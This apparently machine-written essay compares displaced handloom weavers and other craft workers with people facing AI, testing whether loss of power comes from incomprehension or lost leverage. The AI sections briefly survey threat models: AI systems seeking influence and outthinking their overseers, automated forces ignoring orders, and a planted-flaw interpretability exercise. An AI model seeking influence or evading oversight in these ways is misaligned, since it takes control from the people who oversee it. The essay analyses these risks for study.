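# Skilled workers who understood the machines that displaced them, and what their history implies about AI

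## Why compare displaced craft workers with people facing AI?

Handloom weavers made cloth on looms they worked by hand and foot. In the early nineteenth century, British manufacturers turned increasingly to power looms, which ran on steam or water, and pay for hand weaving fell. A weaver of those years might have been able to explain how the power loom threw the shuttle, packed the thread and wound up the finished cloth, yet been unable to live on a weaver's wage. Hand compositors, who set type for printers letter by letter, later faced machines that could do their work, as did glass blowers and other skilled workers. Some of these trades fared far better than the weavers did.

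Many researchers fear that people will lose power as AI systems take over work and decisions. One explanation, the comprehension account, is that people lose power over AI-run systems mainly because they can no longer understand them. Another, the leverage account, is that people lose it mainly because others no longer depend on their work or cooperation. The history of craft workers who faced new machines can help test the two accounts against each other, because we can examine how well the workers understood the machines and whether that understanding protected them.

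*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) already connects the weavers' history to AI. According to the paper, power looms raised productivity, but wages stagnated and working conditions worsened because workers lacked bargaining power. The paper also warns that governments may neglect citizens whose labour AI has replaced. The weavers take up only a sentence or two of its case for a tax on AI use, and it does not discuss what they knew about the loom.

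An obvious objection to the comparison is that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so workers could move to other, often more complex jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the starting point for much of the present debate, lists weaving among those tasks. AI may instead compete with people across nearly all mental work and leave them nowhere to move. The fate of one trade therefore cannot show how much a whole population would lose.

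Craft workers who lost their work but kept their knowledge can show whether people lose power because they no longer understand the work or because they are no longer needed to do it. With AI, both may well happen together, since, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, people and firms stop investing in a skill once they expect a machine to take it over. It would then be hard to tell which loss cost people their power.

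### Understanding, leverage and disempowerment

"Understanding" a machine can mean at least three things: being able to run it (operating understanding), to explain how it works (mechanical understanding), or to foresee what it will do to the trade and the economy (system understanding). A mill hand could run a power loom without being able to explain its gearing, and a merchant who had never touched one might foresee its effect on the price of cloth. Similarly, someone may use a chatbot expertly without knowing how it works, and a researcher who studies its inner workings may have no idea how it will affect the job market.

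Leverage is the pressure a group can put on others by withholding something they need, such as labour. Strikes and boycotts both work through leverage. A group has less leverage when the other side can do more without it, so it can lose leverage even if its members are as skilled as before.

Disempowerment here means losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, following Kulveit and colleagues. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of economic influence shrinks even though they may stay comfortable or grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. They expect either to happen through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step without a sudden takeover.

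Power requires both knowledge and the ability to act, and a person can have one without the other. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, with enough capacity to overcome obstacles. The parts of the system that serve the goal must also work toward it in a roughly consistent way. Understanding helps mostly with sensing and deciding, while leverage helps with intervening and overcoming obstacles. A weaver who can explain the power loom may see the situation clearly and know what would improve it, but have no means of bringing that about. A mill owner with plenty of means might still fail by misreading the market.

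### The comprehension account

Kulveit and colleagues apply the comprehension account to whole economies and legal systems. Financial markets might move too quickly for human participants, and an economy run by AI might become too complex for people to regulate or make informed decisions in. They compare people in that position to farm cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". Similarly, if AI systems come to draft and interpret legislation, they may produce rules that suit machines better than human readers, and citizens would need an AI to find out what the law requires of them. Citizens can question a human official, but an automated decision may be too complex for a person to review, and the review might itself rely on more AI.

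An older essay, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), gives a more detailed mechanism. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade a voter can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping the voter decide well is harder, because trial and error gives no clear signal of success, so the helper has to understand what good the help will do and why. Machine learning is very strong at pursuing measurable goals. Christiano therefore expects institutions to chase proxies, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, that will drift away from what people wanted. He expects people to notice and correct the drift for a while. As the system grows more complex, he thinks the corrections will become too difficult for human reasoning, people will leave those to trial and error too, and their control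 over the levers of power will weaken.

The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Christiano argues that restraining them requires some knowledge advantage over them, and that an overseer they can outthink will fail to detect them. He also suggests that certain ways of building AI might improve human "understanding of and hence control over" the reasoning that emerges.

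Even so, the essay only partly fits the comprehension account. Christiano expects people to understand the danger in general terms but to see prevention as a sacrifice, because states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. In one of his scenarios, military leaders give an order and their automated forces do not carry it out. Those leaders may not understand the machinery, but they have also lost the soldiers whose obedience gave them power.

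In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, attributes many of the risks of generative AI to its opacity. Developers set the conditions under which a model learns but do not design the mechanisms that result, so they cannot say precisely why it produces one word rather than another, and they struggle to predict or rule out harmful behaviour. Interpretability researchers try to work out those mechanisms. Amodei expects AI to become central to the economy and national security, and considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how such systems work.

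This is a demand for mechanical understanding, but Amodei does not claim that such understanding would be enough. He concedes a gap between knowing what the parts of a model represent and using that knowledge in practice. Anthropic tried to narrow the gap with an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is evidence that looking inside a model can help engineers who already have the authority to change it, but the exercise did not test whether it helps people without that authority. In a footnote, Amodei also lists economies among the things that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail. This complicates the argument because, if he is right, people can have some control over a system without understanding it in detail.

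*Automation Without Understanding* (2026) applies this worry to the present, when institutions have begun to delegate judgment to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a hypothetical superintelligent ruler and distinguishes lacking access to its reasoning from being unable to understand it. People might see every step and still be unable to follow it. In that case, the tools that Amodei wants would let people see inside the model without restoring anyone's understanding.

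### The leverage account

Kulveit and colleagues' main argument is that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well today partly because they depend on people. These systems cannot run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. People also steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the dependence is a large part of why these systems serve people, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. If AI removes the dependence, deliberate steering weakens too.

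Workers influence the economy through their wages. About 60 per cent of US GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. Once AI does that work more cheaply, income stops flowing mainly to workers, and they have less influence as buyers. Unions lose leverage because employers can use AI instead. Employers can also use AI in industries where people refuse to work on moral grounds.

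States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictatorship needs human agents who might refuse an order. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to fear or please its citizens. According to the paper, redistribution might not solve this. If the state hands out the wealth that AI creates, people come to depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them, so leverage shifts from citizens to the state. All of this could happen even if citizens followed and understood every step.

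David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, said in a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He named the value of labour as the main force for equality that AI would remove. Asked whether trustworthy AI advisers could save people by warning them in time, he called this the biggest reason for hope, but cautioned that everyone may see a bad outcome coming, as with a looming world war, and still fail to coordinate against it.

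Duvenaud's historical example was the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Its members owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. He offered this in conversation, without figures, and hedged it with "as far as I understand". It is little more than an illustration of people who could see a change but did not profit from it.

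Drago and Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) builds the leverage account into a theory of incentives. They argue that powerful actors such as states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt. Silicon Valley firms, for example, did their programmers' laundry because the programmers could leave for a competitor. If powerful actors no longer need people's work, they also lose the reason to pay them, school them or listen to them. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse by ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies. Governments of such "rentier states" live on resource income and have little reason to invest in a population they do not need to tax.

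The comparison also shows where the theory is weak. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 per thousand but was still 109 in 2010. Norway has used its oil wealth to achieve one of the highest living standards in the world. A state that does not need its people's labour may therefore neglect them, but it does not have to. Eibl and Hertog explain welfare policy in such states partly by how threatened rulers feel, which suggests that people without economic leverage may still have political leverage. *The Intelligence Curse* also acknowledges that cultures and institutions strongly resist change and that incentives influence outcomes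 without fully determining them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as a causal sequence in which AIs with general capabilities displace human labour and people then lose their autonomy. The sequence does not include whether people understand the AIs.

### Both accounts in one paper

Some of these writers worry both that people will lose leverage and that they won't understand the systems that govern their lives. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the fullest statement of the leverage account and some of the strongest warnings about incomprehensible systems. In a single paragraph on the AI-run state, Kulveit and colleagues predict that citizens will find government decisions harder to understand or criticise, and that protest will lose its force as the state depends less on their cooperation. Duvenaud also combines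 the two concerns when he describes the future human owner as the "useless head of state" of a machine economy "that you don't understand".

The paper's summary attributes people's loss of influence mainly to machines that compete successfully with them in almost every role, and it lists incomprehension among several things that make the loss worse. But the two can reinforce each other. A public that cannot follow what its government does will not know where to apply the leverage it still has, and people who are no longer paid to do a job will in time forget how to do it. How much each factor contributes matters for policy, because better explanations of AI systems would help a great deal if ignorance is the main problem, but rather little if the main problem is that people are no longer needed.

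### Three claims about understanding and power

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims about understanding as one. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what each implies for a worker like the weaver, who understands the machine and whose work nobody needs any longer.

The sufficiency claim is that understanding is enough to keep power. If it is true, a worker who understands the machine should keep a decent income and some say over the trade, even after employers have found a substitute. A worker who understood the machine thoroughly and lost both would be a counterexample. None of the writers above defends this claim outright, and Amodei's concession about practical use and Duvenaud's remarks about coordination both count against it. But any hope that explaining AI to people will by itself protect them depends on it.

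The necessity claim is that people cannot keep power over a system they do not understand. Christiano comes close to this when he writes that overseers need a knowledge advantage over the systems they hold in check. A weaver who understood the loom could still lose power for some other reason, so no number of ruined experts can refute the claim. Cases in which people kept power over a machine without understanding it could refute it. A mill owner, for example, might have kept power over a loom he could not explain because he owned it and could hire someone who understood it.

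The main-cause claim, which is the comprehension account proper, is that when people lose power over AI-run systems, it is usually mostly because they no longer understand them. The claim allows for exceptions, so one weaver's case cannot settle it. But it implies that workers who kept their understanding should generally have fared clearly better than those who did not, and that those who fared badly anyway should be unusual. The leverage account implies that a weaver's prospects depended on whether anyone still needed hand weaving, regardless of what the weaver knew. Because the main-cause claim is about AI, evidence from looms and printing shops is relevant only to the extent that the same mechanism operates with AI.

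All three claims also depend on what kind of understanding the weavers had. If they could explain every part of the power loom but had no idea what it would do to their trade, a defender of the comprehension account could reply that they lacked the understanding that mattered. On this view, weavers who had seen the danger early would have left the trade or organised in time. That reply fails if the weavers also foresaw the loom's effects.

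## Did the weavers really understand the power loom?

The weavers' history is a test of the comprehension account only if the weavers understood the power loom. Nobody tested their understanding at the time, so historians have to infer it from how closely the power loom resembled the handloom they worked every day, and from what they told Parliament about their trade.

### How a hand loom and a power loom work

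Woven cloth has two sets of threads that cross at right angles. The warp runs the length of the cloth, stretched between two rollers on the loom, and the weft runs from side to side. To weave plain cloth by hand, the weaver pressed a pedal that lifted every other warp thread and opened a gap. A shuttle, which held a bobbin of weft, carried the thread through the gap. The weaver then pulled a swinging frame towards the finished cloth, and a comb in the frame, called the reed, packed the new thread against the last one. A second pedal swapped the raised and lowered threads, and the shuttle came back the other way. Every so often the weaver stopped to wind the cloth onto the front roller and draw fresh warp from the back one. The weaver also had to dress each fresh stretch of warp by brushing on a paste to keep the threads from fraying and letting it dry.

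By 1800 the hand loom was partly mechanical. Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, describes how weavers at first threw the shuttle from one hand to the other, so a cloth wider than a man's reach needed two men. John Kay's fly-shuttle of the 1730s replaced the throw with small hammers at either end of the shuttle's track, which knocked the shuttle across when the weaver jerked a handle. Cotton weavers made little use of the device before 1760, but two generations had worked with it by the time power looms became common.

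Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, patented his power loom in stages up to 1787. It made the same motions as a weaver, in the same order, but a single turning shaft drove them all, and water or steam could turn that shaft. Cranks and cams opened the warp, struck the shuttle and swung the reed in time with one another. Because the machine struck with the same force every time, its cloth was more even than hand-woven cloth. According to Chapman, dishonest manufacturers began stamping hand-made fabrics "power-loom".

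The weaver's attention was harder to replace. A hand weaver who saw a thread snap stopped and tied it, but the early power loom kept running. Cartwright's 1786 patent included a device for stopping the loom when a warp thread broke, and other inventors found a way to stop it when the weft broke. Even with these devices, someone had to stand by to tie the threads and refill the shuttle.

Dressing the warp with paste was another obstacle, because an expensive loom stood idle while a worker did it. In 1803 and 1804 William Radcliffe, a Stockport manufacturer, and his partner patented a way of dressing the warp before it went into the loom, and a mechanism that wound up the cloth as it was woven. Radcliffe had developed both with the help of a mechanic, Thomas Johnson. William Horrocks, also of Stockport, patented iron power looms from 1803 onwards. Progress was still slow. Chapman quotes an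 1819 paper in which John Kennedy reported that one person could tend only two power looms, and doubted whether the labour saved would pay for the machinery and the power.

A hand weaver watching a power loom would have recognised nearly everything that happened to the thread. Some weavers also used Radcliffe's winding mechanism on improved hand looms called dandy looms. The shaft, cams and steam engine were less familiar, but they drove motions the weaver made thousands of times a day.

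In *On Power Looms* (1828), Radcliffe recalled that his father put him to work at the hand loom as soon as he was old and strong enough. One of the improvements that made the power loom profitable therefore came from a trained hand weaver. But he was an employer by then, and he needed a mechanic, so his case is weak evidence of what ordinary weavers knew.

### What weavers told Parliament

House of Commons committees took evidence on the hand weavers' distress in 1808 and again in 1834 and 1835. They wanted to know why pay had fallen and had little reason to ask how a loom worked. The testimony is therefore mostly evidence about the weavers' system understanding, meaning their grasp of the wider trade.

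In 1808 a Mr Ainsworth, who knew the trade around Bolton, blamed low wages on newcomers who sold their cloth for less than it cost to make. He said that established manufacturers then could not sell at a fair price and had to cut wages. The economic historian William Cunningham quotes his evidence in *The Industrial Revolution*. John Crouch, secretary of the Belfast weavers, gave a similar history in a statement to the committee of 1834, reprinted in *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands*. In 1792 masters and weavers had agreed which yarns went with which reeds, so that a weaver could tell from the cloth what he was owed. The agreement held for six years, until manufacturers multiplied and "every new hand found out some new invention to reduce the price of weaving". By "invention" Crouch meant a trick, not a machine. He thought that only a compulsory law could restore uniform prices.

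Crouch did not mention the power loom, and he was right to leave it out for the early years. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, and Chapman thinks their competition was not very serious before 1812 at the earliest. A weaver who blamed power looms for low pay in 1808 would have been wrong about the cause.

According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the MP Davies Giddy gave a different explanation in 1808, arguing that wages had once been too high and had drawn more people into weaving than the trade could support. This is compatible with what Ainsworth and Crouch said, since masters can cut rates only if enough weavers will accept the lower pay. Crouch concentrated on the masters' behaviour, perhaps because a law could change that more easily than it could reduce the number of weavers.

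The witnesses of 1834 knew a good deal about business. Philip Halliwell explained that anyone who could buy a winding machine and a warping mill, and get some yarn on credit, could set up as a master. These small masters had to sell their cloth every week at whatever price they could get, and Halliwell considered them "a dead weight upon the whole trade". John Kingan could name forty or fifty living people who had risen from the hand loom to wealth and position, two of them provosts of Glasgow. Because people moved so easily between weaving and employing weavers, many workers must have known roughly how their employers made money.

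By the 1830s weavers were complaining about machinery. Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*, the record of a debate in 1835, mentions petitions against bad masters and the effects of machines. The select committee put the growth of machinery first among five causes of distress. The others were wartime taxation, changes to the currency that made taxes heavier, exports of British yarn, and competition arising from low profits. Cunningham also quotes a hand-loom weaver who wanted power looms taxed as much as hand weavers, because "then we should have some chance of competing with them". He had worked out that the tax system favoured the power loom, and his remedy resembles the tax on AI use that Irwin, Wu and Barez propose.

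A diary from Oldham shows how closely local people followed the power loom's progress. In the mid-1820s its author, Rowbottom, described weavers who wove two or three narrow pieces side by side and cut them apart afterwards. Chapman treats this as an attempt to escape competition from the power loom. A year later Rowbottom wrote that factories now made anything a power loom could weave, "to the manifest injury of the poor weaver". This was accurate but hardly foresight, since by 1827 even the Select Committee on Emigration, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry*, described the change from hand looms to power looms as "gradual but certain".

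Manchester's small-ware weavers, who made narrow goods such as tapes, connected machinery with their employers' wealth some thirty years before Cartwright's patents. In their rules of 1756, they attributed the masters' "large and opulent fortunes" to Dutch looms, which wove a dozen or more pieces at once, but they did not predict that a machine would replace them. A Manchester factory tried to run Dutch looms by water power in 1765, but it failed because each loom needed a skilled worker's constant supervision.

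Most weavers do not seem to have expected the collapse of their trade. The number of hand looms in Britain held steady or rose between 1820 and 1830, when the power loom was spreading fast. W. E. Hickson, an official who investigated the trade, wrote in 1840 of old weavers who had "lived on in hope of better times". His phrase suggests that at least some of them misjudged the future, though many had nowhere better to go, so staying in the trade does not prove that a weaver failed to see what was coming.

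A weaver could easily underestimate the power loom, as well-informed observers did. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, cite an estimate that by the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a hand weaver. But Cunningham points out that hand weavers' pay had fallen so low that machines saved employers hardly anything on cheap cloth. According to the Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1842, the power loom had a smaller advantage over the hand loom than the spinning mule had over the old spinning wheel. In 1840 it was still doubtful whether machines would ever weave fabrics that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion, such as Paisley shawls. Power looms did eventually take over cloth with woven patterns.

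Understanding the loom better would not have helped weavers much to predict the outcome, because they also needed to understand the factory. Evidence in Cunningham suggests that power-woven cloth could cost slightly more than hand-woven cloth, once the manufacturer had paid for machinery, repairs and wages. But a factory owner could promise a delivery date, while an employer of village weavers could not tell within two or three weeks when the cloth would come back. Gathering workers under one roof also made it harder for them to steal yarn. Cunningham concludes that the deeper competition was between two ways of organising work.

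### Framework knitters and croppers

The framework knitters, who made stockings and lace, left better evidence that they understood their machines. One of their leaders, Gravener Henson, published *The civil, political, and mechanical history of the framework-knitters* in 1831. According to its full title, the book covers "machinery for superseding human labour" across Europe since the fifteenth century and reveals the true cause of the upheavals of the time. Henson set out to explain how the machines had developed and what they had done to society. The opening chapters come from his 110-page manuscript of October 1829, *History of the Framework Knitting and Lace Trades*. He never published the second volume, but a 1970 reprint, *Henson's history of the framework knitters*, includes an extract from it.

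But Henson was exceptional, and his trade differed from the weavers'. The stocking frame still ran on human effort, and Cunningham notes that most knitters hired their frames and worked them at home. They naturally understood a machine they operated themselves. Henson's work proves that a workers' leader could master the history and mechanics of an industry, but not that workers typically understood machines that did the job without them.

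The croppers, or shearmen, of Yorkshire did face such a machine. They finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and cutting it level with heavy hand shears. The shearing frame held similar shears in a carriage and moved them across the cloth by water power, so a cropper could see his own tool at work inside it. Two local smiths, Enoch and James Taylor of Marsden, near Huddersfield, built shearing frames. According to local tradition, the croppers who smashed the frames in 1812 called their sledgehammers "Enoch".

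Workers could smash a machine without knowing how it worked. Cunningham interprets the attacks as the most obvious way for croppers and knitters to take revenge on their employers. The earlier legal campaign is better evidence of understanding. According to the modern introduction to the House of Commons' 1806 *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture*, textile workers had demanded the enforcement of old laws on machinery and apprenticeship, some dating from 1563. They had recognised the threat while Parliament could still act, and they knew which laws might slow it down.

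### How skilled were the weavers?

Weavers may have found the power loom easy to understand partly because plain weaving was simple. Chapman writes that coarse weaving required no special skill and that people could learn it quickly. A speaker in the 1834 Commons debate said that poverty forced weavers to put their children to work at the loom at eight to ten years old. In *The Decline of the Handloom Weaver*, the local historian William Turner describes calico and fustian, two common cotton cloths, as "easily woven", and says that this allowed high wages to draw in many newcomers.

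Fancy weaving required a more elaborate harness, because the weaver or an assistant had to raise different groups of warp threads in a set order to make a figured cloth. Paisley alone had 5,000 looms of this kind by the early 1840s. Chapman says weavers ordinarily set up their own looms, but many could not set up these harnesses, and employers sometimes hired specialists to prepare looms for new work. Some weavers evidently did not master every part of the hand loom, let alone the power loom.

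Few of the weavers could have built an iron power loom, which took a foundry and skilled machine-makers. But someone could understand what a power loom did without being able to build one or run one profitably. Even investors struggled with the machine. A factory at Pollokshaws in Glasgow installed the latest improvements and still lost money for many years.

Acemoglu and Johnson describe the weavers' skill in two ways that seem contradictory, but each is true of some weavers. In their introduction, they write that power looms displaced "several hundred thousand skilled and well-compensated artisan weavers". Later they call weaving a trade that was "easily learned" and that generally needed no great skill or established expertise. Officials who examined the trade in 1839 sorted the work into four classes, according to whether it needed neither strength nor skill, only skill, only strength,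 or either both or unusual skill. Weavers in the first class suffered most, while those in the last still earned a fair wage.

On Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, the number of hand weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820, so more than half of the later workforce must have joined after 1788. Many of those recruits probably learned only the plain work. The good pay of the 1790s does not prove that weavers were skilled either, because spinning machines had produced so much cheap yarn that manufacturers needed people to weave it. An "artisan" in this trade was often someone who worked at home, kept his own hours and sold cloth instead of labour. That independence did not require years of training. The phrase in the introduction fits the muslin weavers of the 1790s well, but it is too generous for the several hundred thousand people to whom it refers.

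### How much they understood

There is strong evidence that hand weavers could understand how to operate a power loom. They could run their own looms, and most could surely have learned to run the new one, since employers gave the job to girls and to women assisted by children. According to History of Information's caption for an 1835 engraving of Richard Roberts's iron looms, mainly women and children operated them. Few hand weavers took such jobs in the early years. They disliked fixed hours and factory discipline, which Chapman says is partly why nearly all the first power-loom weavers were women.

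The evidence that weavers understood the power loom's mechanics is moderate and mostly indirect. An experienced weaver could very likely explain what the loom did to the thread and why each motion followed the last. He is much less likely to have been able to explain the gearing or the steam engine, and none of the testimony from 1808 or 1834–35 described here settles the matter. Henson shows that a leader in a related trade could understand much more, while the croppers' familiarity with the parts of the shearing frame supports only a modest claim.

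The evidence for system understanding is mixed. The weavers' spokesmen explained the causes of falling pay well, and by the 1830s weavers knew that the power loom was a serious competitor. But there is only weak evidence that ordinary weavers foresaw their ruin in time to prepare for it. A defender of the comprehension account can therefore still argue that most weavers lacked foresight, but not that they failed to understand the machine itself.

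## What happened to the handloom weavers, and why could they not prevent it?

In 1806 the average hand weaver in the British cotton trade earned 240 old pence, or one pound, a week. The average fell to 99 pence by 1820 and 75 by 1830. The statistician G. H. Wood published these figures in 1910, and Acemoglu and Johnson base their account of the weavers on them. Workers in cotton factories earned 121 pence in 1806 and 124 in 1820. Within fourteen years, hand weavers went from earning about twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less.

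### How far pay fell

Weavers' earnings varied widely around Wood's averages. They were paid by the piece, so their weekly income depended on how fast they worked, and rates differed from town to town and month to month. When rates fell, many weavers worked longer to make up the difference. By the 1830s a day of 14 to 16 hours was common, so pay per hour probably fell even further than pay per week. Much of the evidence comes from inquiries that Parliament held in response to the weavers' petitions, and petitioners have a reason to exaggerate. Acemoglu and Johnson accept the decline as real, partly because the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond found that observers with no sympathy for the weavers had described it too.

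Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimated weavers' pay without relying on weavers' own accounts. He took the price of a standard cotton cloth and subtracted the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's costs and income. His results broadly match the older estimates, but they also show that 1806 was an unusually good time to be a weaver. Around 1770 a Manchester weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. Abundant machine-spun yarn then made weavers scarce, and from the late 1790s they earned more than labourers for about twenty years. Part of the fall in pay after 1806 was therefore the loss of a premium that machine spinning had created. But pay kept falling, and by the middle of the nineteenth century building labourers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers.

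A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much food a weaver's weekly pay could buy. Between 1797 and 1804, that pay was nearly 27 shillings, enough for 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of butcher's meat, which the committee averaged to 281 pounds. For 1818 to 1825, the average was 103 pounds. Potatoes dominate this average, so it is a poor guide to what families ate, but it gives a rough idea of how much they lost.

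The average also confused people at the time. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* record for 28 July 1835, John Maxwell, a Scottish MP who supported the weavers' cause, said that a weaver in 1797 could buy 281 pounds of flour, nearly three times the correct amount. Maxwell was describing a single "very intelligent" witness, and 27 shillings is well above Wood's average for 1806, so the committee's starting point may be the pay of a good weaver in a good year.

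According to its accounts, a family of six near Colne, in east Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and had 46 shillings and 9 pence left after loom repairs, rent and similar costs. By 1820 the family had about 18 shillings left each week for food and clothing, and by 1833 only 7 shillings and 9 pence.

### The timing problem

Weavers' average weekly pay fell by 165 pence between 1806 and 1830, and 141 pence of that fall had happened by 1820, when power looms were still scarce. The table compares pay with the numbers of hand weavers and power looms. The last column roughly estimates how many hand weavers the power looms could replace if each loom did the work of one to three people.

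| Year | Average weekly pay (old pence) | Hand weavers | Power looms | Hand weavers the looms could replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 | 184,000 | very few | very few |
| 1813 | no figure | 212,000 | 2,400 | 2,400–7,200 |
| 1820 | 99 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 14,150–42,450 |
| 1830 | 75 | about 240,000 | no figure | no figure |
| 1833 | no figure | 213,000 | about 100,000 | 100,000–300,000 |

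None of these numbers is exact. Wood gives 188,000 hand weavers for 1835, while another source gives 250,000 for 1834. In his 1969 history of the handloom weavers, Duncan Bythell warned that the early counts were unreliable but thought 200,000 to 250,000 was about right for the peak.

The range of one to three weavers per loom fits Allen's technical figures. A good hand weaver sent the shuttle across about 100 times a minute, but spent a third of the working day setting up the loom and mending threads, so the effective rate was 65. William Horrocks's loom of 1803, the first power loom to succeed commercially, managed about 35. By around 1820 improved versions had roughly matched the hand weaver's effective rate. But a mill could run them for 12 to 14 hours a day, whereas Allen estimates that a hand weaver normally worked 47 and a half hours a week. If the mill ran six days a week, each loom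 would have done the work of one and a half to two hand weavers.

In 1820, the power looms could do the work of between 6 and 18 per cent of the hand weavers. The historian David Landes's estimate that one boy on two power looms could match up to fifteen hand weavers would raise the share to 44 per cent, but he meant it as a maximum, and for the better machines of the mid-1820s.

The number of power looms may still understate their effect, because weavers were paid what remained of the cloth's price after all other costs. In Allen's model, cutting the price of a standard piece by about 11 per cent, from 279 pence to 249, would have reduced a good weaver's earnings in 1800–14 to a building labourer's wage. The weaver made about two pieces a week and would have lost the full 30 pence on each. A modest amount of machine-made cloth could therefore have hurt weavers badly if it lowered the price.

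Extra cloth did the same harm whether it came from power looms or hand looms, and most of it came from hand looms. The trade gained 56,000 hand weavers between 1806 and 1820, more than the power looms could have replaced even if each loom did the work of three weavers. On these figures, power looms supplied between a fifth and somewhat more than two-fifths of the added weaving capacity, and less if existing weavers worked longer hours. For the years up to 1813, their share was between 8 and 20 per cent. Power looms therefore probably explain less than half of the fall in pay by 1820, and almost none of the distress of 1808.

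Acemoglu and Johnson link the wage collapse of the 1810s to the growing use of power looms, but there were too few looms for this to be the main cause. They also quote the labour historian E. H. Hunt, who thought the mechanisation of weaving after 1820 did most to force wages down, but on Wood's figures the worst of the fall was over by then. Mechanisation better explains why pay never recovered. Britain's annual imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. Manufacturers exported some of the yarn, but without power looms that growth might still have made weavers scarce again.

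### Overcrowding, slumps and wage cuts

Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* describes how, in the boom years, so many farm labourers left the land for the loom that farmers had to raise wages to get workers. Radcliffe, the Stockport manufacturer, recalled people turning barns and outbuildings into loom-shops. Basic looms were cheap and plain weaving was easy, so the trade could not keep newcomers out. The number of weavers kept growing even when pay collapsed, and was 28,000 higher in 1820 than in 1813. Some of the new weavers were weavers' children, and others were migrants, especially from Ireland.

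Hand weavers could evidently become very poor without competition from power looms, which had hardly reached the silk trade by 1818. John Bowring, an MP with many hand weavers among his constituents, told the Commons in 1835 that ordinary silk-ribbon weavers had been earning only five and a half shillings a week in 1818. This was less than Wood's average for cotton weavers in 1820.

War and trade slumps caused many of the sudden drops in wages. In February 1808, according to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* record, the inhabitants of Oldham petitioned Parliament about a trade depression that had cut wages further than any they remembered, and said their employers could not afford to help. In a debate that May, Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer, blamed the closing of foreign markets, while Alexander Baring blamed the Orders in Council, Britain's own wartime restrictions on trade. Hansard records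 no mention of power looms in the debate.

Weavers' wages did not return to their old level after the war. Cunningham explains in *The Industrial Revolution* that British spinners could again sell yarn to German manufacturers, who had it woven abroad, so peace helped the spinners but not the weavers. The family near Colne earned 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 24 in 1817. Their earnings rose to nearly 29 shillings in 1818 and then fell again. If slumps had been the only problem, pay should have recovered fully when trade did. Slumps probably pushed pay down, and the large number of weavers probably kept it low.

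Weavers often blamed their employers. According to Cottontown, a local-history site for Blackburn, the "putters-out", who gave out yarn to weavers at home, undercut one another ruthlessly and passed the cost on to the weavers. W. E. Hickson, an official, thought that prosperous manufacturers never started a round of wage cuts, which fits the weavers' complaints about small masters who had to sell at any price. But employers could make these cuts only because there was a surplus of weavers, so when one refused the work, another would take it.

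Employers might also have used the threat of power looms to hold down pay before they owned any. Hand weavers in Stockport certainly felt the threat, and told Parliament in 1823 that improved machines threatened to leave a large population with no means of support. How much the threat lowered their pay is harder to say. In at least one district, the threat alone had not lowered wages. An official's report of 1840, quoted in Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, covers a clothmaking district near Gloucestershire where power looms were uncommon. Wages there had not changed for many years, although the official expected the spread of power looms in Gloucestershire to bring them down soon.

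Overcrowding therefore looks like the most important cause of the fall up to 1820. Slumps triggered the sharpest drops, and power looms contributed towards the end of that period. From the mid-1820s, the power loom was the main obstacle to recovery.

### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, changed his mind during these years about whether machinery could reduce the demand for labour. In 1817 he rejected the writer John Barton's argument that it could, and in 1819 he told the Commons that it did not. He had some reason to think so. The Hammonds describe how spinners rioted against machines in 1779 and then stopped, because the expanding trade soon provided work for anyone whom a spinning machine displaced. Much of that work was in hand weaving.

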